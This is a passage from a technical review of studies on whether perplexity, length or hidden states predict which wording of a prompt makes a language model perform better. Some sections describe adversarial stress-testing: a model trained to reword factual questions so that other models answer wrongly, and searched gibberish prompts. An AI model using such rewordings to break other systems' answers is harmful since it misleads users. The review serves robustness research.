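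The Spearman correlation between perplexity and accuracy was negative for 15 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Nine of the positive correlations and six of the negative ones were statistically significant. The larger OPT-IML model had positive correlations in four of its six, though all were small.

Accuracy still varied a good deal with the wording. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, OPT 30B averaged 82.9% with instructions like "Must you find this movie review positive?" and 66.0% when "might" replaced "must". Rare words often did no harm. OPT-IML 30B scored 92.9% on IMDB when the instructions called the text an "appraisal" and 88.8% when they called it a "review", although most instructions in its training data used "review".

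Both studies tested OPT 30B on IMDB. Gonen and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.22 between perplexity and accuracy, and Leidinger and colleagues found −0.37. Both were significant, so the direction of the relation must depend on which instructions are in the set, or on details such as the sample of reviews. This makes it hard to treat the relation as a general rule of prompting. The studies also cover different ranges of perplexity. Machine paraphrases vary more than sentences that differ in one verb, and a wider range makes a real relation easier to detect. The strong results on AG News could therefore be real even if perplexity is useless for choosing between close variants.

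### Choosing a template for each input

In an earlier study, *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to BERT and RoBERTa, older models that fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. They worked mostly with Chinese data. To classify a review, they put a short template in front of it, such as a blank followed by "pleased", and the model filled the blank with "very" or "not". Their method, Perplection, tries every template on every review. It fills the blank with each word in turn, averages the perplexity of the two resulting texts, and keeps the template with the lowest average. SPELL picks instructions for a whole task, whereas Perplection can pick a different template for each input.

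In a pilot with four templates, the one using "pleased" had a perplexity of 14.07 and an accuracy of 73.12% on shopping reviews, while the one using "good" had a perplexity of 18.45 and an accuracy of 55.68%. A nonsensical template about colours had the highest perplexity on all four datasets and an accuracy near 50%, the level expected by chance.

The main experiment compared Perplection with a random choice of template. With handwritten templates, Perplection raised average accuracy on eight Chinese datasets by 9.3 points for RoBERTa and 4.3 points for BERT. On three English datasets, the gains averaged about 1.7 points. With machine-generated templates, it beat random choice in 11 of 16 comparisons. Lu and colleagues attributed this weaker result to the templates being so alike that their perplexities hardly differed.

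They also counted how often the method chose each of seven handwritten templates on four sets of reviews. It picked the second-best template about 60% of the time and the best about 10%. It almost never picked the templates with which RoBERTa could barely tell good reviews from bad ones. This is more encouraging for predicting bad prompts than the accuracy gains are. But there were only seven templates, and they were ranked by average accuracy over all the reviews.

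Lu and colleagues found that adding nonsense to a text can lower its perplexity. A short, sensible Chinese sentence had a perplexity of 17.21, which fell to 5.85 when they put a long run of nonsense in front of it. The nonsense repeated itself, which probably made its words easy to predict. Across their datasets, average perplexity fell as texts got longer, so they had to keep their templates to similar lengths. Comparing a terse instruction with a wordy one raises the same problem. Gonen and colleagues checked whether length could explain their own results and found only weak correlations between length and performance, almost none of them significant.

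Perplexity is one of several ways to choose an instruction without labels. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023) lists it beside methods that use the model's predictions. One of these chooses the instruction with the highest mutual information between inputs and predictions, so the predictions vary across inputs but the model is confident in each one. Methods that use predictions require running the task first, so they are not pre-execution signals.

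### Rewriting an instruction towards low perplexity

All the results so far compare instructions that already exist, so something else about the familiar ones could explain why they do better. A stronger test is to lower the perplexity of an instruction and see whether accuracy rises. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, do roughly this. Their method writes a paraphrase one token at a time, using two sets of probabilities. The first comes from a paraphrasing model, which sees the original instruction and a request to reword it. The second comes from the target model, which will later do the task and sees only the new wording so far. The next token is the one that maximises

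α × ln p(token | target model) + (1 − α) × ln p(token | paraphrasing model)

With α at 0.5, both models have equal weight. Suppose the paraphrasing model gives "classify" a probability of 0.5 and "decide" 0.3, while the target model gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The scores are ½(ln 0.1 + ln 0.5) ≈ −1.50 for "classify" and ½(ln 0.4 + ln 0.3) ≈ −1.06 for "decide", so the next word is "decide". A second version keeps several partial paraphrases at each step and continues those with the lowest perplexity under the target model.

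Raising α too far destroys the instruction's meaning. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the original instruction asked for the sentiment of an excerpt, contained some random characters, and had a perplexity of 78.12. A modest α produced a faithful rewording with a perplexity of 24.90. The largest α in the example produced an instruction to find the remainder when 101 is divided by 10, with a perplexity of 4.53. Low perplexity is only useful among texts that still describe the task, a condition Gonen and colleagues had attached to their hypothesis.

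The main tests used Mistral-7B and Starling-7B, both trained to follow instructions, on the same seven classification tasks as SPELL, with five original instructions per task. The first version of the method raised average accuracy by 2.64 points for Mistral and 1.85 for Starling. Mistral's gains were fairly widespread, including 4.52 points on AG News and 3.68 on Newspop, with no change on Tweet Offensive. Starling's gain came from the grammar task, where its accuracy rose from 55.18% to 69.62%. On the other six tasks, its accuracy fell by about 0.2 points on average.

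Liu and colleagues also tested paraphrasing without controlling perplexity. This raised perplexity in 13 of 14 cases and mostly lowered accuracy, which they take as evidence that controlling perplexity matters. Some of their SPELL results are evidence against this. For Mistral on the grammar task, SPELL's instructions had about half the perplexity of the originals (8.24 against 15.72), but accuracy fell from 61.76% to 43.42%.

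They then calculated the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for each task.

| Task | Mistral, Pearson | Starling, Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE CoLA | −0.62 | −0.83 |
| Newspop | −0.88 | −0.69 |
| AG News | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| IMDB | −0.04 | −0.60 |
| DBpedia | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Emotion | −0.57 | −0.96 |
| Tweet Offensive | −0.48 | −0.05 |

These correlations look stronger than the earlier results, but each appears to rest on only five points, the average perplexity and accuracy for each of five methods: the original instructions, SPELL, plain paraphrasing and the two versions of the new method. With five points, a correlation must be at least about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. Plain paraphrasing also has a disproportionate effect on the results. For Mistral on the grammar task, the correlation is −0.62 with all five methods and +0.98 without plain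 paraphrasing.

AG News is the only task here with a positive correlation for both models, although OPT 175B had its strongest negative correlation on it. Liu and colleagues suggest that familiar phrasing helps less on AG News because distinguishing its four categories requires precise wording. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the OPT result on the same data. Training in following instructions may have changed which instructions work best for these models, but we can't tell from these data.

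### Newer models

Two more recent studies are relevant, though neither repeats the design of Gonen and colleagues. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) compared the perplexity of mathematics problems with the share of 16 attempts that a model got right. The Spearman correlation was between −0.17 and −0.23 for six models, including −0.17 for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. Because the study compared different problems, differences in their difficulty could explain the entire correlation.

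*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) compares two wordings of the same problem. GPT-4o-mini rewrote school math problems from GSM8K with more common and with rarer words, ten versions of each. The team kept the versions with the most and least frequent words, then used only the 738 pairs in which three annotators agreed that both versions meant the same as the original. Switching from the rare to the common wording raised accuracy from 60.70% to 68.70% for GPT-4o-mini, from 63.55% to 71.54% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 80.49% to 88.75% for Llama-3.3-70B. On commonsense questions, the gain was about two points.

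The eight-point gain comes from comparing wordings of the same question, so it is better evidence about wording than a correlation between problems. But the frequency of each word in a public list is a cruder measure than perplexity, since it ignores word order and the model. The comparison also uses deliberately extreme wordings, and a sentence full of rare words may be unclear in ways that annotators with English degrees overlook. Leidinger and colleagues, who swapped single words in an instruction, found no consistent link between word frequency and accuracy. Strange vocabulary seems likely to hurt accuracy, but it is much less clear that frequency can rank two wordings that both sound normal.

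### From the average input to a single request

In the experiments on whole-task instructions, each data point is one instruction's average over hundreds of inputs. These averages contain too little noise to weaken the measured correlations much, so the near-zero correlations on several tasks are probably as weak as they look.

The averages also don't show which instruction works better on a particular input. Suppose that instruction A gives the right answer on 70 inputs out of 100 and instruction B on 60. Both might be right on 40 inputs, A alone on 30, B alone on 20 and neither on 10. A predictor that always prefers A is correct about the task as a whole, but on the 50 inputs where only one instruction is right, it picks the wrong one 20 times, so its accuracy there is only 60%. Perplexity would be less accurate than that whenever it ranked B above A.

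The averages also cannot show how perplexity relates to score across different wordings of a single request. Cao and colleagues tested this relationship on RobustAlpacaEval.

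## Perplexity and rewordings of a single request

Cao and colleagues computed the perplexity of the eleven wordings of each request in RobustAlpacaEval under the model that would answer them. For each request and model, they then took the Pearson correlation between the eleven perplexities and the model's eleven win rates. If wordings with lower perplexity worked better, as Gonen and colleagues proposed, most of these correlations would be negative.

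Cao and colleagues called a correlation weak or absent if its absolute value was at most 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.6, and strong above 0.6. For the three Llama 2 models, about 45% of cases were weak or absent, and the researchers describe the spread over the three bands as fairly balanced. Positive and negative correlations were almost equally common. Two Gemma models and Mistral-7B gave similar results. Cao and colleagues plotted no correlations for ChatGPT, possibly because perplexity requires the probability of every token in the prompt. When Leidinger and colleagues wrote in 2023, OpenAI's interface returned only the top five log-probabilities.

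### What chance alone would produce

With only eleven wordings, unrelated numbers often look related. If perplexity and win rate were independent and at least one of them followed a normal distribution, the probability density of a correlation r would be proportional to (1 − r²)^3.5. About 63% of correlations would then lie within 0.3 of zero, 32% would be moderate and 5% strong.

The 45% that looks like a failure for perplexity is 18 points lower than chance would give. With 100 requests per model, the standard error of the chance share is about 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. Within single requests, perplexity and win rate seem to be more strongly related than unrelated numbers would be, but the relationship is positive for some requests and negative for others.

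Perplexity may matter for many requests, but in different directions. An unusual wording might help when it is more specific and hurt when it is merely odd. A predictor could not use this effect without knowing the direction in advance. Suppose the correlation between perplexity and output quality is −0.5 for half the requests and +0.5 for the other half. Choosing the wording with lower perplexity would then pick the better of two about 67% of the time in the first half and 33% in the second, or 50% overall.

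Lopsided scores, such as the win rates near the extremes in the spam request, could produce the 45% only if few correlations were strong, which does not fit a fairly balanced spread. If perplexities and scores are paired at random, the average squared correlation is exactly 1/(11 − 1) = 0.1, whatever the shape of the scores. Suppose 35% of the correlations were moderate and 20% strong. Even if every one of them were at the bottom of its band, the average square would be at least 0.35 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.10, and in practice it would be well above that.

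Similarity among the wordings is harder to rule out. GPT-4 wrote all ten paraphrases of a request in one response, and some of them probably share phrasing. Those will tend to have similar perplexities and similar win rates, so the eleven wordings carry less information than eleven independent ones. If they carried only as much information as six independent wordings, chance would make 44% of the correlations weak and 21% strong, which fits the reported pattern without any effect of perplexity.

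Both remaining explanations require the win rate to depend on the wording. If the scores varied only through random sampling and grading, the shares would stay near 63%, 32% and 5%. The wide spread is therefore some evidence that part of the gap between the best and worst wordings is real, which single runs could not show directly.

For prediction, the split between positive and negative correlations matters more than their spread, because noise does not reverse a correlation. If the measured correlation averaged −0.15, about two thirds of the requests would have negative correlations. The split is almost even, so any consistent advantage for familiar wordings is smaller than that average would imply.

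### Min-K% Prob

The correlations between win rate and Min-K% Prob were weakly positive and not statistically significant. A higher Min-K% Prob means that even the least expected tokens are fairly familiar, so the positive direction is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis.

In principle, Min-K% Prob suits the problem better than perplexity because it can detect a single misleading word. But the least expected tokens in a request often belong to content that every wording has to keep, such as the word "Dermatologists" in the spam request. One of the examples that Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4 to show how to paraphrase contains a long passage in clumsy English about a photo-editing business. The sample paraphrase changes "I have this text" to "I possess this text" and keeps the passage. Most of the least expected tokens in a request like this are probably in the passage, so Min-K% Prob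 would barely differ between wordings.

### Why the results for whole tasks can still hold

Gonen and colleagues found mostly negative correlations for instructions, and the results for single requests do not refute that finding. The two experiments differ in at least four ways, any of which could weaken the relation.

Averaging over inputs is probably the most important factor, since a score on one input depends on much more than the instruction's general quality. The accuracies of OPT's handwritten instructions have a standard deviation of 6.86 points, or a variance of about 0.005. A single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of up to 0.25, so an instruction's general quality explains about 2% of it. Much of the rest comes from question difficulty, which is the same for every wording, so general quality may explain closer to 4% of the variance between wordings of one input.

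At 4%, a correlation measured on averages is multiplied by √0.04 = 0.2 on single inputs. Bloom's average correlation of −0.34 with accuracy on the classification tasks becomes −0.07. About 59% of inputs would then have a negative correlation, which could easily look like an even split in a test with 100 requests. OPT's −0.77 on AG News, the strongest of all, becomes −0.15. The 4% estimate is rough, but it shows that perplexity could be a useful guide to instructions and nearly useless for a single request, even with the same models and the same underlying relation.

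Another difference is that the models tested on RobustAlpacaEval were trained to follow instructions, unlike OPT and Bloom. The best available comparison is between OPT 30B and its instruction-trained version, OPT-IML 30B. Leidinger and colleagues gave both models the same instructions.

| Dataset | OPT 30B | OPT-IML 30B |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | −0.37 | 0.18 |
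| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| CommitmentBank (the same kind of task) | −0.59 | −0.12 |

The numbers are Spearman correlations between perplexity and accuracy. The larger OPT model's four negative correlations all moved towards zero or became positive after instruction training. OPT 1.3B and its instruction-trained version did not show this pattern, and OPT 1.3B had a correlation of 0.43 on CommitmentBank before instruction training. The rewriting experiments on the instruction-trained Mistral and Starling also gave mostly negative correlations, though from only five points each.

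A third difference is how the experiments measured performance. Gonen and colleagues' results suggest that the relation doesn't arise just because their label score comes from the same model as the perplexity. Across the seven classification tasks, perplexity's average correlation with accuracy was the same as with the label score for OPT, and stronger for Bloom. But a graded free-text answer is very different from a one-word label. GPT-4 Turbo compares whole answers, and it may reward thoroughness or tone, which have no obvious connection with how familiar the request was to the model.

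Finally, people had checked the wordings in RobustAlpacaEval for fluency, which probably removed the strangest ones. If the spread of perplexities shrinks to a fraction u of what it was and the underlying relation is linear, a correlation r becomes

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If the correlation is −0.5, halving the spread of perplexities weakens it to −0.28, and quartering the spread weakens it to −0.14. How far this applies is uncertain, because Cao and colleagues report the correlations but not the perplexities, and the paraphrases differ from one another in most of their words.

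These differences occur together, so comparing the two experiments can't show which matters most. Averaging would be the easiest to isolate. One could use the same instructions and models as Gonen and colleagues but compute the correlation separately for each input instead of on the averages.

### Prompts that nobody would write

Familiar language could help a prompt work without being necessary. Several researchers have used automatic search to find effective prompts that look like nonsense.

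In one example from *Unnatural language processing* (2023), OPT-1.3B was better at naming the continent on which a place lies when the place name was followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" than by "belongs to the continent of". The nonsense includes the name of a continent, which may hint at the kind of answer wanted. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, solved a maximum-likelihood problem to find unintelligible replacements for ordinary prompts. These produced similar behaviour to the originals and also worked on other models.

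*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on newer models. It searched for system prompts (text the model receives before each question) that were unrelated to the task. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, wrote 24 candidates, and a filter removed any that contained words related to the task. The search then scored the rest on questions with known answers, kept the best five and asked for 24 variations on them, repeating this for three rounds. In another experiment, the candidates were mostly digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants, with just enough English to specify the answer format.

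The table shows accuracy on the science questions of GPQA.

| Model | Best of seven standard prompts | Readable but irrelevant | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.67 | 32.22 | 29.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.00 | 31.85 | 29.26 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.44 | 33.33 | 35.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.11 | 54.44 | 55.19 |

Gibberish scored within about three points of readable but irrelevant text on every model. Compared with standard prompts, such as a request to reason step by step, it did clearly better on the largest model, about as well on OLMo and worse on the two smallest. The standard prompts' scores are all multiples of 1/90, so the test probably had 90 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 5 points.

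Any advantage may also come from the English that remained. If a standard prompt led Qwen3.5-27B to format its answers in a way the scoring program misread, a prompt that fixed the format would raise the score whatever else it contained. The questions also stayed in plain English, so the model could still tell what to do. The experiment still shows that the text around a question can be very unfamiliar without ruining the answer, which a rule based on perplexity would not predict.

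These nonsense prompts don't contradict the hypothesis of Gonen and colleagues, which covers only reasonable descriptions of the task. They also came from a search that kept whatever scored well. An ordinary user will almost never type one, so wrongly flagging them would matter little in practice. But they make it less likely that familiarity itself causes good answers, and more likely that perplexity, where it is a useful predictor, is a proxy for something else.

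### Length, syntax and complexity

Cao and colleagues argued that a feature of the text alone can't identify the worst prompt, because each model does badly on different wordings. That argument rules out a single rule for all models, but each model might still have its own pattern, such as doing badly on long prompts. Cao and colleagues did not test whether longer or more complicated wordings do worse.

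Leidinger and colleagues found that the effect of instruction length depends on the dataset, even for a single model. They used the same set of instructions on RTE and CommitmentBank, since both ask whether one text follows from another. With OPT-IML 30B, longer instructions went with lower accuracy on RTE (a Spearman correlation of −0.31) and higher accuracy on CommitmentBank (0.43). Their most accurate instruction for OPT-IML 1.3B on IMDB was the statement "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." It scored 97.6% on IMDB but barely above chance on SST-2, which also asks whether a film review is positive. The number of dictionary meanings a word has predicted accuracy no better than the word's frequency did.

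Sometimes the model did better with no instruction. On BoolQ, OPT-IML 30B scored 72.0% without one, while each type of instruction that Leidinger and colleagues tried averaged between 62% and 68%. In such cases, the properties of an instruction's language can't explain much.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, ran a much broader test on 120 tasks and five open models. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 rewrote each task's instruction in 26 ways, each applying one kind of linguistic change. They then correlated Llama 3 70B's performance with three measures of how far a rewrite departs from the original: the difference in the number of tokens, the average shift in the position of shared words, and the share of words that the two versions don't have in common. Each correlation averaged 0.02 over all tasks. The highest correlation in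 any of the 24 groups of five tasks was 0.14, for question answering, which is unremarkable for the largest among that many groups.

These near-zero results are weaker evidence about length than they seem, because the measure of length is the absolute difference in tokens. A rewrite ten tokens longer counts the same as one ten tokens shorter, so if longer instructions helped and shorter ones hurt, the two effects would cancel.

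Some of the rewrites also changed the meaning. Adding the word "concise" to a request for a headline raised the output's word-overlap score against a reference headline from 0.60 to 0.78. The edit is tiny by any of the three measures, but it adds a requirement that the headline be short. A feature that counts changed words can't distinguish a word that adds information from one that doesn't.

Wahle and colleagues also tested familiarity without perplexity, by finding the passage most similar to each rewrite in FineWeb, a collection of 350 billion tokens of web text that they used as a proxy for the models' training data. Rewrites that improved performance were not generally more similar to FineWeb text than the originals were. The kind of change also didn't predict whether a rewrite would help or hurt. Changes to word forms, such as swapping one modal verb for another, improved summarisation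 by 23.6% with the 104-billion-parameter Command R+ and worsened it by about 16% with both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

### Wordings that break a correct answer

The most direct evidence on rewordings of single questions comes from Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reword factual questions so that another model would get them wrong, and rewarded it only when a judge model found the meaning unchanged. They tested each rewording only on models that had answered the original question correctly, with random sampling turned off. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, one rewording made a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B fail on 40.12% of the questions it had got right, and at least one of five rewordings did so on 86.70%. For GPT-5 the figures were 9.91% and 26.04%.

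Yu and colleagues compared rewordings that broke Qwen2.5-3B's answer with rewordings that did not. The two groups overlapped heavily in how much they changed the word count and the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure, which rises as clauses nest inside one another. When the researchers compared group averages on a common scale, the harmful rewordings were slightly longer, had somewhat more complex syntax and turned verbs into nouns less often. These differences are consistent but small, so a predictor built on them would do little better than chance on a single rewording.

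Two features of the experiment may hide a stronger relation. The prompt for the rewording model suggested passive voice, double negatives and nested clauses, so there were probably few simple rewordings for comparison. The comparison also mixes different questions. The model may fail to recall a weakly learned fact under almost any rewording, yet recall a well-learned one even when the rewording is clumsy. This would make any effect of length among wordings of the same question harder to detect.

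If training makes a model better at writing harmful rewordings, there must be some pattern for a predictor to learn. Results on TruthfulQA suggest that training mostly taught the model to preserve the original meaning, and taught it only a modest amount about which rewordings do harm. Training raised the share of Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers that a single rewording broke from 32.93% to 47.97%. It also raised the share of rewordings that kept the original meaning from 64.68% to 87.46%, and only those could count as failures. Dividing the first share by the second gives an approximate failure rate among faithful rewordings, which rose only from about 51% to 55%. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives a rise from 53% to 63%. The division is rough because the shares of faithful rewordings cover all the questions, not only those each model had answered correctly.

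## Hidden states as a guide to which wording is worse

Hidden states carry far more detail about a prompt than perplexity, which is a single number. In Llama-2-7b-chat, every token has a vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer. The model computes its answer from these vectors, so apart from random sampling, whatever makes one wording work worse than another must be somewhere in them. It is less clear whether a method that uses little compute can find it before the model starts to answer.

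### A projection and a probe

Cao and colleagues first looked for a pattern by eye. They took Llama-2-7b-chat's hidden states for the wordings in RobustAlpacaEval and reduced each to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted each wording as a point, coloured by how its score ranked among the eleven wordings of its request. They found good and bad wordings mixed together, and report the same result for five other models.

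The plot is weak evidence, because principal component analysis chooses its directions without using the scores. The hundred requests cover very different subjects, so the directions with the most variation probably reflect subject. All eleven wordings of the spam request would then land close together, and the difference between its good and bad wordings could lie in any of the thousands of directions that the plot leaves out. Subtracting each request's average vector first, as Bulut did with repeated answers to mathematics problems, would remove most of the effect of subject.

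The second test was a probe, a three-layer neural network that turns a wording's hidden state h into a single score r(h). Cao and colleagues trained it on pairs of wordings of the same request, one of which had scored higher than the other. The training maximises the average over all pairs of

ln σ( r(h_better) − r(h_worse) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the probe scores the better wording 1.2 and the worse one 0.2. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the pair contributes log 0.73, or about −0.31. Swapping the scores would make the contribution −1.31, and equal scores would make it −0.69. The formula uses only score differences between wordings of the same request, so learning which requests are hard does not help the probe.

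They divided the data 3:1 into training and test sets in two ways. In the within-request split, the probe trained on about eight wordings of every request and then ranked the other three. In the across-request split, it trained on all the wordings of 75 requests and ranked those of the remaining 25. Pairwise accuracy was close to 50% in both splits.

### How much the null result shows

A hundred requests with eleven wordings each give 5,500 pairs, but only ten independent differences per request, because each request's 55 pairs all come from the same eleven scores. This leaves about 750 independent differences for training in the across-request split and about 700 in the within-request split. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so even a linear probe could fit any ranking of the training wordings perfectly, including a random one, and a three-layer network can do so more easily. A probe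 that memorised the training pairs would perform at chance on new ones even if the hidden states held a usable signal.

The test sets are also small. If a probe ranked wordings at random, its accuracy over 25 requests would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, or about 3.2 points for the within-request split, which has three test wordings per request. "Near chance" therefore probably covers anything from about 45% to 55%.

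Noise in the scores makes a modest signal look smaller. Suppose a probe's output correlates at 0.5 with the true quality of the wordings, which would make it a useful predictor. If the reliability of the measured scores is 0.25, the probe's expected accuracy is about 58%, and 25 test requests should be enough to detect the signal. If the reliability is 0.10, the expected accuracy is only 55%, and the signal could easily go undetected with 25 requests.

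The choice of model may also have hurt the results. Llama-2-7b-chat's win rates were low, so many of its scores must lie near zero. The training formula gives as much weight to a pair of wordings whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point as to a pair ninety points apart, even though the smaller difference is nearly all noise. Training only on pairs with a large gap might have helped. They also tried only one kind of probe on one model, and they don't name the layer or token whose state they used.

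The result rules out a strong, simple signal that a small network could learn from a few hundred examples, but there could still be a weaker signal, or one that takes thousands of requests to learn.

### Distance from the original wording

Fu and Barez argue that the worst wording of a request tends to lie far from the original wording in the model's hidden space, a signal they claim the probe missed. Measuring this distance requires no training, unlike a probe, so the shortage of examples matters less.

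They ran Llama-2-13b-chat on RobustAlpacaEval and graded the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that combines 19 qualities such as helpfulness, verbosity and safety. They represented each wording by the hidden state of its last token after layer 20 of 40, and measured the Euclidean distance between these vectors. The claim rests on two observations:

- The distance between the original and the worst paraphrase was larger on average than the distance between any two paraphrases of the same request (p < 0.05).
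- Across the 100 requests, the distance between the original and the worst paraphrase had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the drop in quality between them (p < 0.05).

In both cases, Fu and Barez scored all the answers to identify the worst paraphrase, then measured its distance. That is a legitimate way to look for a pattern, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the worst paraphrase from the distances alone.

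The first observation also compares distances from the original request with distances between paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases together, so they probably resemble one another more than they resemble the original. If every paraphrase is at a distance of 10 from the original and 7 from each of the others, the worst paraphrase is farther from the original than the paraphrases are from each other, but so is the best one. The fair comparison is between the worst paraphrase's distance from the original and the average distance of the other nine from the original.

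The second observation has one data point per request, so differences between requests could produce it. A request with a long pasted passage leaves little to reword, so the hidden states of its paraphrases will probably be close together and the answers similar in quality. A one-line question leaves room for larger differences in both. Distance and quality drop would then rise together across requests, even if distance were useless for choosing between the ten paraphrases of any one request. Pooled scores have the same problem. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.53 from 100 requests.

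Fu and Barez could have tested the claim by ranking the ten paraphrases of each request by distance from the original and comparing that ranking with the paraphrases' scores. By chance, the farthest paraphrase would be the worst for about 10 requests out of 100, with a standard error of 3, so 20 or more would be good evidence. A more sensitive test would correlate distance with score within each request and average the 100 correlations. By chance, that average would fall within about 0.07 of zero. Neither test would have required new runs, because Fu and Barez already had every distance and score.

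Even a positive result might be hard to use. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-13b-chat's best wording scored far above the original on average. If the best paraphrases are as distant from the original as the worst, distance only identifies wordings that change the answer a lot, without showing whether they improve it. Fu and Barez don't report how distant the best paraphrases are.

They then built a training method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, on this claim. It adds a vector to the model's hidden states instead of writing paraphrases, and makes that vector as large as possible while keeping the change in loss on the correct response within a set limit. It then trains the model to respond well despite the vector. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the average worst win rate rose from 1.44 to 1.99 for Llama-3-8b and from 0.01 to 1.59 for Mistral-7b-v0.3. For Llama-2-13b, tested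 on only 40 requests, it rose from 0.04 to 4.01.

These gains are small, and for Llama-3-8b a rival method reached 3.09. In a separate comparison of variants of the method, Fu and Barez report a worst win rate of 4.98 for the full version on Llama-3-8b, instead of 1.99. They don't explain the difference, which is larger than most of the gains. In any case, better training results would show that models benefit from training with disturbed hidden states, not that distance picks out the worst wording.

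Yu and colleagues used a similar distance, computed at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, to study rewordings that turned correct answers into wrong ones. They measured the distance between the original and reworded questions, first alone and then with the model's answer attached to each. Harmful and harmless rewordings formed different patterns when they plotted the two distances together. But right and wrong answers are different texts, so attaching them will usually increase the distance. The second distance also can't be computed before running the prompt, because it requires the model's answer.

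### Predicting narrower effects of a prompt

Hidden states are much better at predicting whether an answer will have a specific feature. In *Predictive Prompt Analysis*, Lee, Kang and Yoo (2025) studied which of several instructions would most often make a model include a certain structure in its code, such as an error-handling "try-except" clause.

Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a mixture of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often match a feature to a recognisable concept. The model was Gemma-2-2b-it, and its autoencoders had 16,384 features each. The method has three steps:

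1. Run the model on a short text in which a user asks for an example of the target structure and receives a snippet of code, and on the same text without the name of the structure.
2. Add up each feature's activation over the code in both texts, and keep the five features with the largest difference.
3. Combine each instruction with ten programming problems, run these prompts through the model without generating an answer, and compute

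P = Σ over the five features, Σ over the ten problems of (tokens on which the feature is active / all tokens in the prompt)

If a feature is active on 3 tokens of a 60-token prompt, that prompt adds 0.05 to P. The instruction with the highest P should produce the structure most often.

Lee and colleagues compared P with the number of times the structure appeared when the model solved all 427 problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. As a baseline, they generated answers to the ten sampled problems and counted how often the structure appeared. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with the full count. The prompts in the "examples" rows differ in how many worked examples they contain.

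| Target | Ten sampled answers | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 16 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Error handling, examples | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Comments | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Comments, examples | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Print statements | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Print statements, examples | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
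| Average | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Predicting from hidden states took 42 seconds on average, compared with 225 seconds for the ten sampled answers and 9,892 for the full set. It was also more accurate than the ten-answer trial run.

However, each correlation covers only four to eight prompts, and the prompts differ in meaning. The five for error handling include an empty instruction, a mild suggestion ("It might be helpful to add an exception handler") and a direct order. A model will write fewer error handlers when nobody asks for one, and with only five points, the empty instruction alone can produce most of the correlation. Counting how often a prompt mentions the target might predict the results nearly as well, but Lee and colleagues didn't try it.

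The layer 1 results make this sort of explanation more plausible. The hidden states there still mostly reflect the individual words, yet the average correlation is almost as high as at layer 16. Layer 1 did worst on comments, where three of the eight instructions told the model not to write any. The word "comment" may activate the same features whether the instruction asks for comments or forbids them.

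The method would be hard to extend from code structures to answer quality. It works because some prompts ask for the target structure more clearly than others, but every wording of a factual question asks for a correct answer, so there is no corresponding feature to look for. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that users would care more about properties such as correctness, but their evidence that the method can extend to such properties is preliminary. They found features related to "trying again" that led the model to suggest several solutions instead of one, which is still a property of the output's form.

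*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also predicts a narrow behaviour: how strongly a system prompt brings back a trait that fine-tuning gave the model, such as unusual capitalisation. It bases the prediction on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Because that hidden state also depends on the question, the study averages its similarity scores over one set of questions to get one score per system prompt, and measures the behaviour on another set. Lee and colleagues likewise add up their signal over ten problems. Both methods predict an instruction's typical effect over many inputs, the setting in which perplexity also worked best, but someone with a single request can't combine scores this way.

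### Distance limits the change but not its direction

Why would the distance between two wordings say so little about which is better? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a theory that helps to answer this, although they set out to explain why equivalent prompts give different outputs at all. They treat the part of the model above a given layer as a function that takes the last token's hidden state h and returns the log-probability of a particular next token, such as the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice test. If two wordings have hidden states h₀ and h₁, and g is the gradient of that function at h₀, then to a first approximation

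ln p(token | h₁) − ln p(token | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

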